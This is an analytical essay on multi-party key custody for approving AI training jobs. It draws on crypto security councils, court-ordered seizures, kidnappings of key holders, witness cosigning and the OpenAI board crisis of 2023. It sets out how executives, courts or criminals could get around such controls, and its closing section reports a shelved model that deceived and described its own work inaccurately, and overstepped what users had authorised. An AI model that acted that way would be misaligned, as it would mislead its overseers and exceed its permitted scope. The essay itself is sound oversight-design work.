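The lab would probably publish the employer row, which looks good. But an executive who can give orders to IT could have someone restore the backups and sign as all nine holders. Deleting the backups would not be enough, because IT could still report a director's device as lost and register a new key in that director's name.

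The lab can fix most of this cheaply. Each holder should buy a device, create the key on it without IT's help, and confirm the public key in person when the lab installs it in the gate. Replacing a key should require the stricter quorum that approves rule changes. IT would then have no more control over the keys than any other department, though the lab would still have to stop IT from altering the gate.

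Using two hardware vendors helps only if the lab assigns the devices carefully. If vendor A supplied two directors, two safety staff and one outsider, a flaw in its devices could still be enough for a quorum. The lab should buy all the insiders' devices from one vendor and both outsiders' devices from another, so that every approval needs devices from both vendors. In the last row, both outsiders would likewise have to be based outside the US to raise the number to two.

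### Outsiders who can block a decision

Some blockchain projects already have to meet a public standard for independence. A rollup is a network that processes transactions separately and posts the results to Ethereum. Many rollups have a security council, whose members can together replace the rollup's software in an emergency and could therefore steal its users' money. *The Stages Framework*, published by L2BEAT, an organisation that assesses these networks, ranks rollups from Stage 0 to Stage 2. For Stage 1, a council needs at least eight members and a quorum of 75%. Members should be diverse, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and the public should know their names or pseudonyms.

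When t of n members must sign, any n − t + 1 of them can block a decision by refusing to sign. In a council of eight with a quorum of six, any three members can do this. If at least three are outsiders, the company has no more than five votes and can't act alone. Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lists a blocking group outside the main operator as a Stage 1 requirement. According to Bankless, this means at least 26% of members must be independent of the core team.

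L2BEAT's current specification reaches a similar result without a separate clause about outsiders. It counts all the keys one entity holds as a single member, then finds the fewest entities that could reach the quorum. Suppose a council requires 9 of 12 signatures (75%), but one company holds four of the keys. L2BEAT would count nine entities. The company and five others could reach the quorum, so the real threshold is six out of nine, or 67%, and the council fails.

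In the worked lab scheme, the two outsiders form a blocking group under the mixed rule but not under the flat 5 of 9 rule. A blocking group loses its power if the same change can be made more easily another way. According to a 2024 proposal on the voting site Tally, Arbitrum, another rollup, let 9 of its 12 council members change its software immediately but let any 7 do so after a delay. The larger quorum was supposed to stop a malicious change by the smaller one, but the same 12 people were eligible for both, so once seven had agreed, only five were left to object. A lab should apply the independence test to every route to a signed job, including restarts and emergency procedures.

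A high quorum can help an attacker when members have to act to stop something. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives the example of Optimism, whose foundation could take over the process for approving withdrawals. The council could reverse a false result within seven days, but only if 10 of its 13 members agreed. The foundation could therefore have stolen everything by bribing four members to do nothing. Under a 13 of 13 rule, it would have needed to bribe only one. L2BEAT changed its criteria to rule out this arrangement. A lab would recreate the same weakness if its rule changes took effect after a delay unless a quorum of holders cancelled them, which is another reason to let a single outsider cancel.

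Formally independent members may not act independently. Buterin (2025) warned in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* that council members could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. He considered an outside blocking group helpful but "still far from perfect".

It also matters who chooses the members. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that the team behind the rollup Taiko chose its entire council, including some of its own employees. Arbitrum's token holders elect its council for one-year terms, and L2BEAT found that the company operating the network could not count on any member to sign automatically. The drawback is that careful checking usually makes the council take at least a day to act. A lab has no token holders, but it could let the evaluation organisations appoint the outsiders and their replacements.

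Scroll, another rollup, chose its own council but picked capable, independent people. L2BEAT, which helped check Scroll's upgrades, says most members examined each one and often found errors. But Scroll's team kept control of some settings and raised fees over six days without needing the council's approval. It later removed the council. L2BEAT argued that token holders should have voted on the removal, with at least 30 days' notice instead of the usual seven. A lab could remove its outside key holders just as easily unless abolishing their role also required their signatures.

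## Court orders and physical threats against key holders

Choosing independent key holders stops one party from signing for all of them, but a court or a criminal can still force them to sign. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered an English company to seize assets from one of its users, and the company's key holders complied the same day. Two years later, kidnappers in France cut off a man's finger to make his former business partner pay a ransom. A lab has to plan for both threats, because a defence that works against kidnappers may not work against a court order.

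### The Oasis order

In February 2022 a hacker stole 120,000 ether-backed tokens, worth more than $320 million, from Wormhole, a cryptocurrency bridge. Tai Mo Shan, a company linked to the trading firm Jump, replaced the missing money within a day and took over the legal claim to the stolen assets.

In January 2023, the hacker moved most of the proceeds into "vaults" on Oasis, an application for borrowing against cryptocurrency. Smith's *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter* reconstructs the later events from public transaction records. Nine minutes after opening the main vault, the hacker turned on a stop-loss, which would sell the collateral automatically if its price fell. The stop-loss worked by giving an Oasis program access to the vault. Any 4 of Oasis's 12 key holders could replace that program, so they could reach the collateral even though the hacker still had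 the wallet's private key.

Oasis said that a group of friendly hackers showed it this route on 16 February, and that it had not known about the weakness before. Molly White, in *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi*, guesses that the group was Jump, which had the most to gain. Tai Mo Shan then applied for an urgent injunction against Oazo Apps, the company that ran Oasis. *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024) quotes the order of 21 February, which told Oazo to take "all necessary steps" to secure any assets in the hacker's wallet "that can be seized". Oazo's duty therefore depended on what its key holders were able to do, and the order would have achieved little if they had been unable to replace the program.

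Smith's reconstruction shows how they carried it out:

1. Four key holders approved the addition of an outside signer.
2. The new signer cut the waiting period for program changes to zero.
3. The signer replaced several Oasis programs with versions that would allow the seizure.
4. Those programs moved the hacker's collateral and debt into a new vault that Oasis's key holders controlled.
5. The signer restored the original programs, and Oasis removed the signer from the group after 1 hour and 53 minutes.

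Smith thought the signer was probably Jump. Oasis called the signer only a "court authorised third party" in a statement quoted in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million*. A wallet linked to Jump then supplied about $78 million to repay the hacker's loans and release the collateral.

The waiting period had been 30 minutes, which gave users a chance to notice a harmful change and protect their assets. It was useless here because the key holders it applied to could also cancel it.

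Oasis said it complied because the law required it to. A company that defies an English injunction can face heavy fines, and its directors can go to prison. White found no sign that Oazo contested the order, and suspects that it wanted one as cover for something its users would dislike. This is unproven, but Oazo did benefit. It later argued that it qualified for Wormhole's $10 million reward, and settled that claim confidentially in May 2023. White also thinks the key holders were probably all Oazo employees. If so, a single order to their employer was enough to obtain every signature needed.

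A New York court declared in March 2024 that the seized assets belonged to Tai Mo Shan. The hacker never responded to the proceedings. When the English court approved the final transfer on 16 July, the judge still made Tai Mo Shan wait until 19 July in case the hacker wanted to object, because the hacker had received only three days' notice (Pelling, 2024, *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited*). Tai Mo Shan's lawyers wanted an immediate transfer but could not shorten the wait themselves, which made it a better safeguard than Oasis's 30-minute delay. By then the tokens were worth more than $400 million, according to Kobre & Kim (2024), the law firm that ran the recovery.

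### Arbitrum's emergency freezes

Arbitrum's Security Council has used a similar power at its own discretion. Any nine of its 12 members can together change the rollup's software immediately. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from a bridge belonging to Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and left some of it on Arbitrum. Within three days the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million.

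Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the method. The council changed the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name. It used that transaction to move the ether to an address nobody can spend from, then restored the original program. Only a vote by Arbitrum's token holders, through an organisation called Arbitrum DAO, can release the money.

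Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the freeze, and one noted that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing the funds. Another pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limits this ability to recovering stolen money. Several asked for published rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to. One of them believed the authorities had requested this freeze.

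The freeze soon attracted a rival claim to the ether. Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for families with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, served a restraining notice and three writs on Arbitrum DAO, and posted the notice on its forum under a proposal to release the ether. The families are owed more than $877 million, according to Unchained. They argue that the ether is North Korean property because state-backed hackers stole it. Almost 91% of votes cast were for releasing it to a fund for the theft's victims, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that a court order of 1 May restricted the transfer. The families had little hope of collecting from the thieves, but once the council had moved the ether, they had an organisation they could take to court.

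On 30 October, after the Binance theft, the council used the same method to freeze another 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. Binance asked for them back six days later. In its proposal, it promised to cover without limit any legal costs and losses of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the company that develops the software, as 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reported. By December the vote had passed its quorum of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

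Binance's promise is reasonable for people who might get sued for returning stolen property. At a lab, though, an executive could use a similar promise to reassure key holders about signing something they should refuse. The lab should insure key holders in advance, whether they sign or refuse, so that they don't depend on protection from the person asking them to sign.

### Why an available power attracts demands

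White argues that if four people can change a program, so can anyone able to frighten those four, such as a court, an authoritarian government or a criminal gang. A few key holders might go to prison for their principles, but White doubts that enough of them would resist if they faced financial ruin or danger to their families. Arbitrum's experience supports part of this argument. Its council acted voluntarily in April, and by November two groups had formally demanded assets it had frozen.

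The counterargument is that it is good for courts to be able to return stolen money. The Wormhole theft could have ruined thousands of users if Tai Mo Shan had not stepped in, and White accepts that most people were pleased that the assets were recovered. Smith told Blockworks, in *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi*, that "People are not immune to regulation just because they build on blockchain rails." Removing all power to change a program also harms people, because nobody can fix its bugs.

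The harm from coercing key holders depends largely on how broad their power is. According to Galaxy's *Top Stories of the Week*, Oasis said its key holders had this access only to protect users, but that intention didn't limit what they could do with it. To freeze one thief's money, Arbitrum's council had to use a power that let it act in anyone's name. A lab can make its emergency powers narrower, because pausing a job or restoring a previously approved release doesn't require the ability to rewrite the gate. A court or a criminal could still demand a pause, but that would do far less harm than a forced approval.

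### The kidnapping of David Balland

Early on 21 January 2025, kidnappers in central France took David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, and his wife. They drove the couple to separate places and demanded a ransom from another of Ledger's founders, according to DL News. ForkLog, citing the newspaper Le Parisien, reported that they wanted €10 million and sent Éric Larchevêque, Balland's colleague, a video of themselves cutting off one of Balland's fingers.

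Investigators let Larchevêque pay part of the ransom, which kept the kidnappers talking and helped locate them. Police freed Balland on 22 January, and his wife also survived. The authorities later froze and confiscated most of the cryptocurrency. DL News reported in *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case* that, a year after the attack, police said they had arrested everyone who carried it out.

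Balland had not worked at Ledger for about four years, according to *Unchained Physical Attacks Are on the Rise*, a podcast transcript on Jameson Lopp's website. Lopp is a security engineer who keeps a public list of such attacks. The kidnappers could use Balland to pressure someone with money, so he didn't need to have a key. In May 2025, another gang abducted a cryptocurrency entrepreneur's father from a Paris street, cut off one of his fingers and sent the son a video. Police freed the father after two days and arrested seven people, Fortune (2025) reported.

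Lists like Lopp's are the best available evidence on these attacks, but they depend on press and police reports and miss victims who pay and keep quiet. They are also a poor guide to how often an AI lab's key holders would face violence, because a thief can spend stolen cryptocurrency within hours, whereas a signature on a training job has no resale value. A foreign state that wants to sabotage or subvert a model is a more likely attacker than a thief. A lab's own chief executive would more plausibly threaten the holders' jobs or work through the company's investors than use violence, as the pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023 illustrates.

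### What a quorum changes for a kidnapper

A gang has to capture only one person if that person can sign alone, but with a 4-of-7 quorum it has to capture four people before any of them can warn the others. If each raid had an independent 50% chance of success, four raids would all succeed about 6% of the time. A gang with enough people to raid all seven homes would capture at least four holders half the time, but every failed raid would probably bring the police.

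This calculation is too optimistic if the holders care about one another. Balland's kidnappers seized only one couple to put pressure on Larchevêque. A gang could take one holder's child and tell four holders to sign, and all four might agree without individual threats. A quorum also increases the number of possible hostages. Seven holders with four close relatives each make 35 people to protect, compared with five for a single holder.

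When a quorum is required, a threatened holder can truthfully say, "I can't do this alone". This helps only if the attacker knows it's true before kidnapping a holder, so a lab should publish its approval rule even if it keeps some of the holders' names private.

A lab can recover from coerced signatures more easily than a cryptocurrency exchange can. A stolen payment can be impossible to reverse, but a large training job runs for weeks, so the holders can stop it and discard its checkpoints once anyone held hostage is safe. The lab should therefore let a holder withdraw a signature at any time without having to prove coercion.

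### Duress codes and enforced delays

A duress code is a second PIN that appears to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. A lab could put two signing keys on each holder's device, one for ordinary use and one for use under threat. The gate would appear to accept either, and a monitoring service outside the lab would check which one was used. If it was the duress key, the service would alert the police and the other holders, and the job would not start.

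An attacker who has read about the duress code can demand both PINs, or hold the hostage until the job is visibly running. The gate could start a harmless job to look convincing, but an executive with access to the machines would soon notice. A duress code is also the wrong response to a court order, because pretending to comply could be contempt of court. The code is most useful against outsiders in a hurry, and less useful against an attacker who can watch the lab's systems.

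A delay between the last signature and the start of a job makes an attacker hold hostages for longer. Balland was free the day after his abduction, and the entrepreneur's father after two days, so a three-day delay would have outlasted both kidnappings. Two cases are too few to show that most kidnappings end that quickly, but three days is only about 2% of a 20-week training run.

The delay must apply to every large job, and the holders who approve the job must not be able to shorten it the way the signers at Oasis did. Someone the attacker doesn't control must also be able to cancel the job during the wait. A delay can give the lab or an outside key holder time to appeal a court order, but it can't defeat the order, since a judge can wait for the delay to end.

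### Different countries and concealed identities

If an approval needs signatures from people in two countries, a court in one of them may be unable to compel enough key holders. An English injunction against one English company was enough at Oasis, but it might have failed if the other necessary holders had worked for independent organisations abroad.

Borders give less protection when countries cooperate. The English court enforced a New York judgment against the Wormhole hacker, even though nobody knew who or where the hacker was. A New York court allowed the families' lawyer to serve papers on Arbitrum DAO, even though it has no obvious home country. A lab is much easier to find, and a court could order the company itself to change the gate, even if its foreign key holders objected. Each additional country whose key holders must sign also gives another government a way to block the lab's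 work.

Key holders are harder to kidnap if their names are secret, and White notes that anonymous holders are ostensibly less open to attack and coercion. But the public can't check whether anonymous holders are independent. The chief executive, whom the scheme is meant to restrain, could also probably learn their names from contracts, payments or the review meetings. A lab could instead name the organisations that hold keys but not the employees who have the devices. Each organisation would know whom to protect, and outsiders could check that the organisations were separate.

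### Witnesses who make secret signatures visible

In 2016, the computer scientists Ewa Syta, Bryan Ford and colleagues proposed a method, witness cosigning, for situations in which someone has stolen a signing key or forced its owner to use it. Their protocol, CoSi, doesn't try to keep the key safe. It makes the key's signature worthless unless a large group of independent witnesses has seen the same file:

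1. The owner of the key sends the file to the witnesses through a branching network, so that no single computer has to contact them all.
2. Each witness carries out basic checks and records the file in a log.
3. The witnesses combine their signatures into one short signature, with a note of who was missing.
4. The computer that receives the file rejects it if too few witnesses took part.

Syta and colleagues tested the protocol with thousands of simulated witnesses, and signing took only seconds. The receiving computer checks the witnesses' signature before it accepts the file, whereas Certificate Transparency relies on someone checking the logs. The computer can do this without contacting anyone, so the check works even if an attacker controls its internet connection.

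Twenty universities and safety organisations could each run a witness for a lab, and the gate could refuse any large job without signatures from at least 15 of them. The witnesses would see only the hash of the job manifest, so they couldn't judge the job. An attacker could still force the key holders to approve a job, but couldn't hide that an approval had happened.

The gate has to enforce this check, so an executive who can rewrite the gate can still bypass the witnesses. CoSi also uses Schnorr signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge, so a lab with only 20 witnesses would do better to collect a separate post-quantum signature from each one.

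### Apple's destroyed cards

Destroying a key is the safest way to keep a court or a kidnapper from obtaining it. Apple keeps encrypted copies of customers' saved passwords so that people who lose their devices can recover the passwords. HSMs guard these copies and destroy a customer's record after too many wrong guesses at the passcode. Their firmware enforces the limit, and changing the firmware requires a set of administrators' cards. According to Apple's security guide, the company has destroyed those cards. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told a conference in August 2016 that staff had put them through a blender.

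A company that keeps such a power can be ordered to use it. In February of that year, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software that allowed unlimited guesses at the passcode, and to sign it so that the phone would accept it. Apple didn't know the passcode, but it had the signing key. Apple fought the order. In March the government found another way into the phone and withdrew its request, so the courts never settled whether they could make Apple sign.

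Apple can't give the same help with its existing password HSMs, because nobody has the cards. A government could still order Apple to build a new, weaker service and move customers to it. That would take longer and involve more people than signing one file, and the old records would remain protected until customers moved.

A lab can't destroy all the keys to its training rules in this way. A limit on passcode guesses can stay the same for years, but a lab has to update its data filters, reward settings and behaviour specification as its models change and researchers find mistakes. It must also replace its signature algorithm if someone breaks it. A gate that nobody could update would eventually block useful training or fail to stop harmful training, and the lab would have good reason to bypass it.

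The lab could make a few simple rules permanent. Firmware on the accelerators could require every change to the other rules to wait at least two weeks and appear in the witnesses' logs, and the lab could destroy its own means of changing that firmware. The key holders could still update the data filter, but neither they nor the chief executive could make an update immediate or secret. If a permanent rule were wrong, the lab would have to install new hardware to correct it. An executive could also install new hardware to evade the rules, but replacing thousands of chips is slow, expensive and difficult to hide. The chip manufacturer would have to give up its power to change the permanent rules too, or a government could demand that it change them.

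### Orders to sign and orders to stay silent

A government might order a lab to train a model that favours the government's interests, or to remove a control that hinders military work. Under the mixed rule from the worked scheme, the government would need five signatures, at least one from an outsider. It could serve orders on all five holders, but each could consult a lawyer and object. The two outsiders could block the job by both refusing, unless the government had power over at least one of them.

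The government could more easily order the company to change the gate, much as the FBI asked Apple for new software rather than a passcode. The key holders would then receive no order. Checks on the accelerators and checks by outside witnesses would make such a change harder to carry out and harder to hide. The lab would still have no right to disobey a valid order, and if it designed its scheme to let it disobey, it would probably lose the government's trust and might lose in court.

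An order to stay silent does more damage to the scheme, because the outsiders' main power is often to warn people. The lab could partly address this by requiring every holder to include a sentence with each signature stating that nobody has used an order or a threat to make them approve the job. The gate would reject a signature without that sentence. A holder under a secret order would have to lie or leave the sentence out, and leaving it out would stop the job without revealing the order. Courts may be reluctant to make someone lie, but the law differs between countries, and a judge might treat the omission as a forbidden disclosure. The lab should get legal advice on this before it appoints key holders.

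A chief executive could also welcome a court order. If White is right about Oasis, the company wanted a judge to require what it was already willing to do. An executive who wanted to drop a training control could likewise decline to fight a lawsuit from a friendly customer or investor, then tell the key holders that they were legally required to comply. A judge may hear only one side at first, as happened in DigiCert's case.

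The lab's contracts with its outside key holders should therefore require the lab to show them any legal demand that affects the gate, unless the law forbids this. Each outsider should have a lawyer whom the lab pays for but can't dismiss, and the lab should agree not to oppose an outsider's request to be heard in court. An executive could still lose a case on purpose, but an outsider would have had the chance to argue it properly.

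## The OpenAI board under pressure in November 2023

An executive can overcome the people who hold formal power without a court order or physical coercion. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days, the board had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. Nobody disputed the board's authority to remove him, so the episode is a good test of whether people with formal power over an AI lab can keep using it.

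### From removal to return

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three of its nine directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four.

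- **On Friday 17 November**, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had almost no warning.
- **Over the weekend**, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
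- **On Monday**, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 people had signed the letter when reporters first published it, and eventually more than 700 of roughly 770 did. Sutskever was one of them.
- **Late on Tuesday**, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return.

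Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

The staff had a safe alternative to staying at OpenAI and a financial reason to want Altman back. Their letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. Many employees may also have believed that the board was wrecking the company. Both motives led to the same demand, so it's impossible to tell from the number of signatures which mattered more.

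### What the directors said, then and under oath

The board's announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no example. OpenAI's new directors received a review by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2024 and published only a summary. The summary said the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also said the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

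More detail emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point, according to Newsday. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the directors, RTÉ reported. Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Other witnesses said Altman resisted the board's oversight.

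According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of misunderstandings. Quartz (2026) reported that he called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had barely justified it.

The board's critics are right that it handled Altman's removal badly. It asked 770 people and a major investor to accept a drastic decision without evidence, and it had not secured the support of Murati, the executive it chose to replace him. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange shown at the trial in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

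Defenders of the board's secrecy also have a good argument. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors kept their plan to fire Altman secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. The speed with which he gathered support suggests they were right to worry. But secrecy left them without allies when they needed to defend the decision.

### Why the directors gave way

Nobody broke a rule to reverse the board's decision. Only the directors could elect or remove directors, so Altman had no legal way to replace them. They agreed to their own replacement because the likely consequences of holding out were getting worse. If the staff left, the directors would control a company with hardly anyone in it, while the same people continued the same work at Microsoft. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power.

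Suppose a director rates Altman's return as a loss of 10 and the company's collapse as a loss of 30, and expects to lose nothing by holding out if the staff are bluffing. The expected loss from holding out is 30 times the chance that the threat is real, which is less than 10 only if the director thinks the chance of a bluff is more than two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but they show how 200 more signatures and a job offer from Microsoft could change a director's vote by making the threat more credible, without changing the director's opinion of Altman.

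The directors didn't all weigh the consequences the same way. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who had helped start the process, said on Monday that he regretted it. He also had far more to lose financially than the outside directors, who held no shares in OpenAI. At the trial, he estimated his stake was by then worth about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported. No evidence shows that money changed his mind, but a lab shouldn't give a key to someone whose wealth depends on how they use it.

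### Whether a signing key would have helped

There is a strong case that keys would have changed nothing. The directors already had a power that nobody could take from them, and they gave it up. If they had held signing keys, the staff could have demanded that they give those up too, and the outgoing directors could have signed an amendment appointing their successors. The staff could also have moved to Microsoft and trained models there on machines with a different gate or none.

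The first argument for key custody is that refusing a key is a smaller decision than dismissing a chief executive. Dismissal was the board's main power, and using it put everyone's job and shares at risk. A key holder can refuse one training job and leave the rest of the company running. It would be much harder to persuade 700 people to threaten to resign because an outsider wouldn't approve a job with its data filter turned off. The key holder could also point to the manifest as evidence, whereas the board gave the public only a general complaint about candour.

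Vacancies can also lower the number of votes a board needs, while a gate's threshold stays fixed. When three of OpenAI's directors left earlier in 2023, the number of votes needed to remove the chief executive fell from five to four. Under the mixed rule from the worked lab scheme, launching a large job requires approval from two of three directors, even if some have left. If two resigned under pressure, their departure would block the job. An executive would have to get them to sign before they left or wait for their replacements.

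Waiting periods would have mattered too. If new key holders had needed 21 days' notice, directors chosen on 21 November could not have signed anything until 12 December. By then, staff might have calmed down and the old directors might have explained themselves, or the staff might have left in the first week.

Multi-party key custody looks useful against an executive who wants to remove one control quietly, but much less useful in an open fight over who runs the company. The lab can make a refusal to sign less likely to become such a fight by giving keys only to people who can't dismiss the chief executive.

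### Who can replace each key holder

The worked scheme gives keys to directors, safety staff and outsiders. Each group depends on different people:

| Key holder | Who appoints them | Who usually pays them | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company director | Shareholders, or a body with special voting rights | The company | Usually whoever can appoint them |
| Member of safety staff | The lab's management | The lab, often partly in shares | The lab's management |
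| Outside evaluator | An outside organisation | That organisation, sometimes using fees from the lab | That organisation, though the lab can end its access |

Safety staff know the most about a training job but are the easiest to replace. Most employees in California work "at will", so a lab can dismiss them without giving a reason. An executive could also move a key holder to another team and say the key belongs to whoever holds the old job. Directors are harder to remove, but November 2023 showed that an executive doesn't always have to remove them formally. The embedded evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI are employed by other organizations but depend on the labs for access.

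### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI has since given its board a more specific power over safety. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that in September 2024 the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee that could delay model launches. When OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions that protect the committee.

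The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. When directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors facing another staff revolt would therefore have a legal reason to disregard the share price, although they could still decide that a collapse would harm the mission.

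The committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases. The approval right might also cover training, because the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it defines a safety decision. A disloyal model used only inside the company might never come before the committee as a release.

The committee's members are also close to the company they oversee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, reports that all the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that at least two directors, including the chair, must serve only the nonprofit within a year. OpenAI had not named the second by September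 2026, about a month before the deadline. The campaign also found no public evidence that the part-time committee had dedicated staff.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial partly answers this criticism. He said the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, had delayed others by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee does some real work, but it has not yet had to hold out against a chief executive who disagreed.

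Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the company than OpenAI's board, but its power is less direct. Its five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, according to Anthropic. The number of directors they elect increases over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trust would elect a majority within four years.

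| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The nonprofit's board | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Main power | To approve safety and security actions and halt releases | To elect and remove some directors |
| Members' ties to the company | All but the chair also sit on its board | No financial stake in it |
| Who can weaken it | The nonprofit's board, after notifying the state | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |

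The trust could replace directors who let a chief executive turn off training controls, but its published powers don't let it stop the training job itself. Replacing directors is also a drastic step that investors and staff might resist, which was the difficulty OpenAI's old board faced. Stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so investors would have a lawful way to win that dispute.

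The trust's independence would be most useful in choosing key holders. The trustees could appoint the outsiders who sign training jobs and leave the technical work to them. At OpenAI, a key would naturally go with Kolter's seat, but the other directors should not be able to take it away after he refuses to sign. At present, nearly all the people who could replace Kolter are directors of the company he can restrain.

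### Terms, notice and protection from retaliation

Fixed terms make key holders slower to replace. Suppose three directors with keys serve three-year terms, with one seat coming up each year. An executive who could influence every appointment would still need between one and two years to install the two friendly directors that the mixed rule requires. Anthropic's trustees were originally to serve one-year terms, which seems short for a key holder. A single five-year term would give the holder less reason to please whoever would otherwise decide on reappointment.

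Removal only for cause means someone must prove misconduct or incapacity before dismissing a holder early. Delaware law, which governs both companies, makes this the default when a company staggers its directors' terms. The California memorandum doesn't set fixed terms for the committee or limit the reasons for removing its members. A lab's rule should state that refusing to sign is never cause for removal, and should let an outside arbitrator decide disputed cases. Otherwise an executive could call a refusal "failure to cooperate". The lab should also set aside an outsider's fees for the whole term at the start, so that nobody can withhold them after a refusal.

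OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change of control or the loss of its right to appoint the company's directors. It must also give advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how much. California's listed requirements don't include notice of replacing the committee's members, but Delaware's broader requirement for notice of significant changes in corporate governance might. Notice gives the state time to object or go to court, but not the power to veto a change.

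California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A lab may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large labs must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an employee who reported that an executive had skipped a data review might not be protected.

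SB 53 also has gaps for key holders. Outside directors and evaluators aren't employees, and the law protects people who report a danger rather than people who refuse to sign. California's general labour law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but turning off a company's own training control may be legal. A lab therefore has to protect key holders' right to refuse in their contracts, with compensation large enough to make firing a holder for refusing expensive.

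### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it failed to check back for further directions.

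The cancellation is evidence that commercial pressure does not always win. It came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. A company in that position has good reasons to release a model with modest faults and promise to fix them later.

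It is not clear from public accounts whether Jain, Altman or the Safety and Security Committee made the final decision. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays came four months earlier, so it doesn't show who made this decision.

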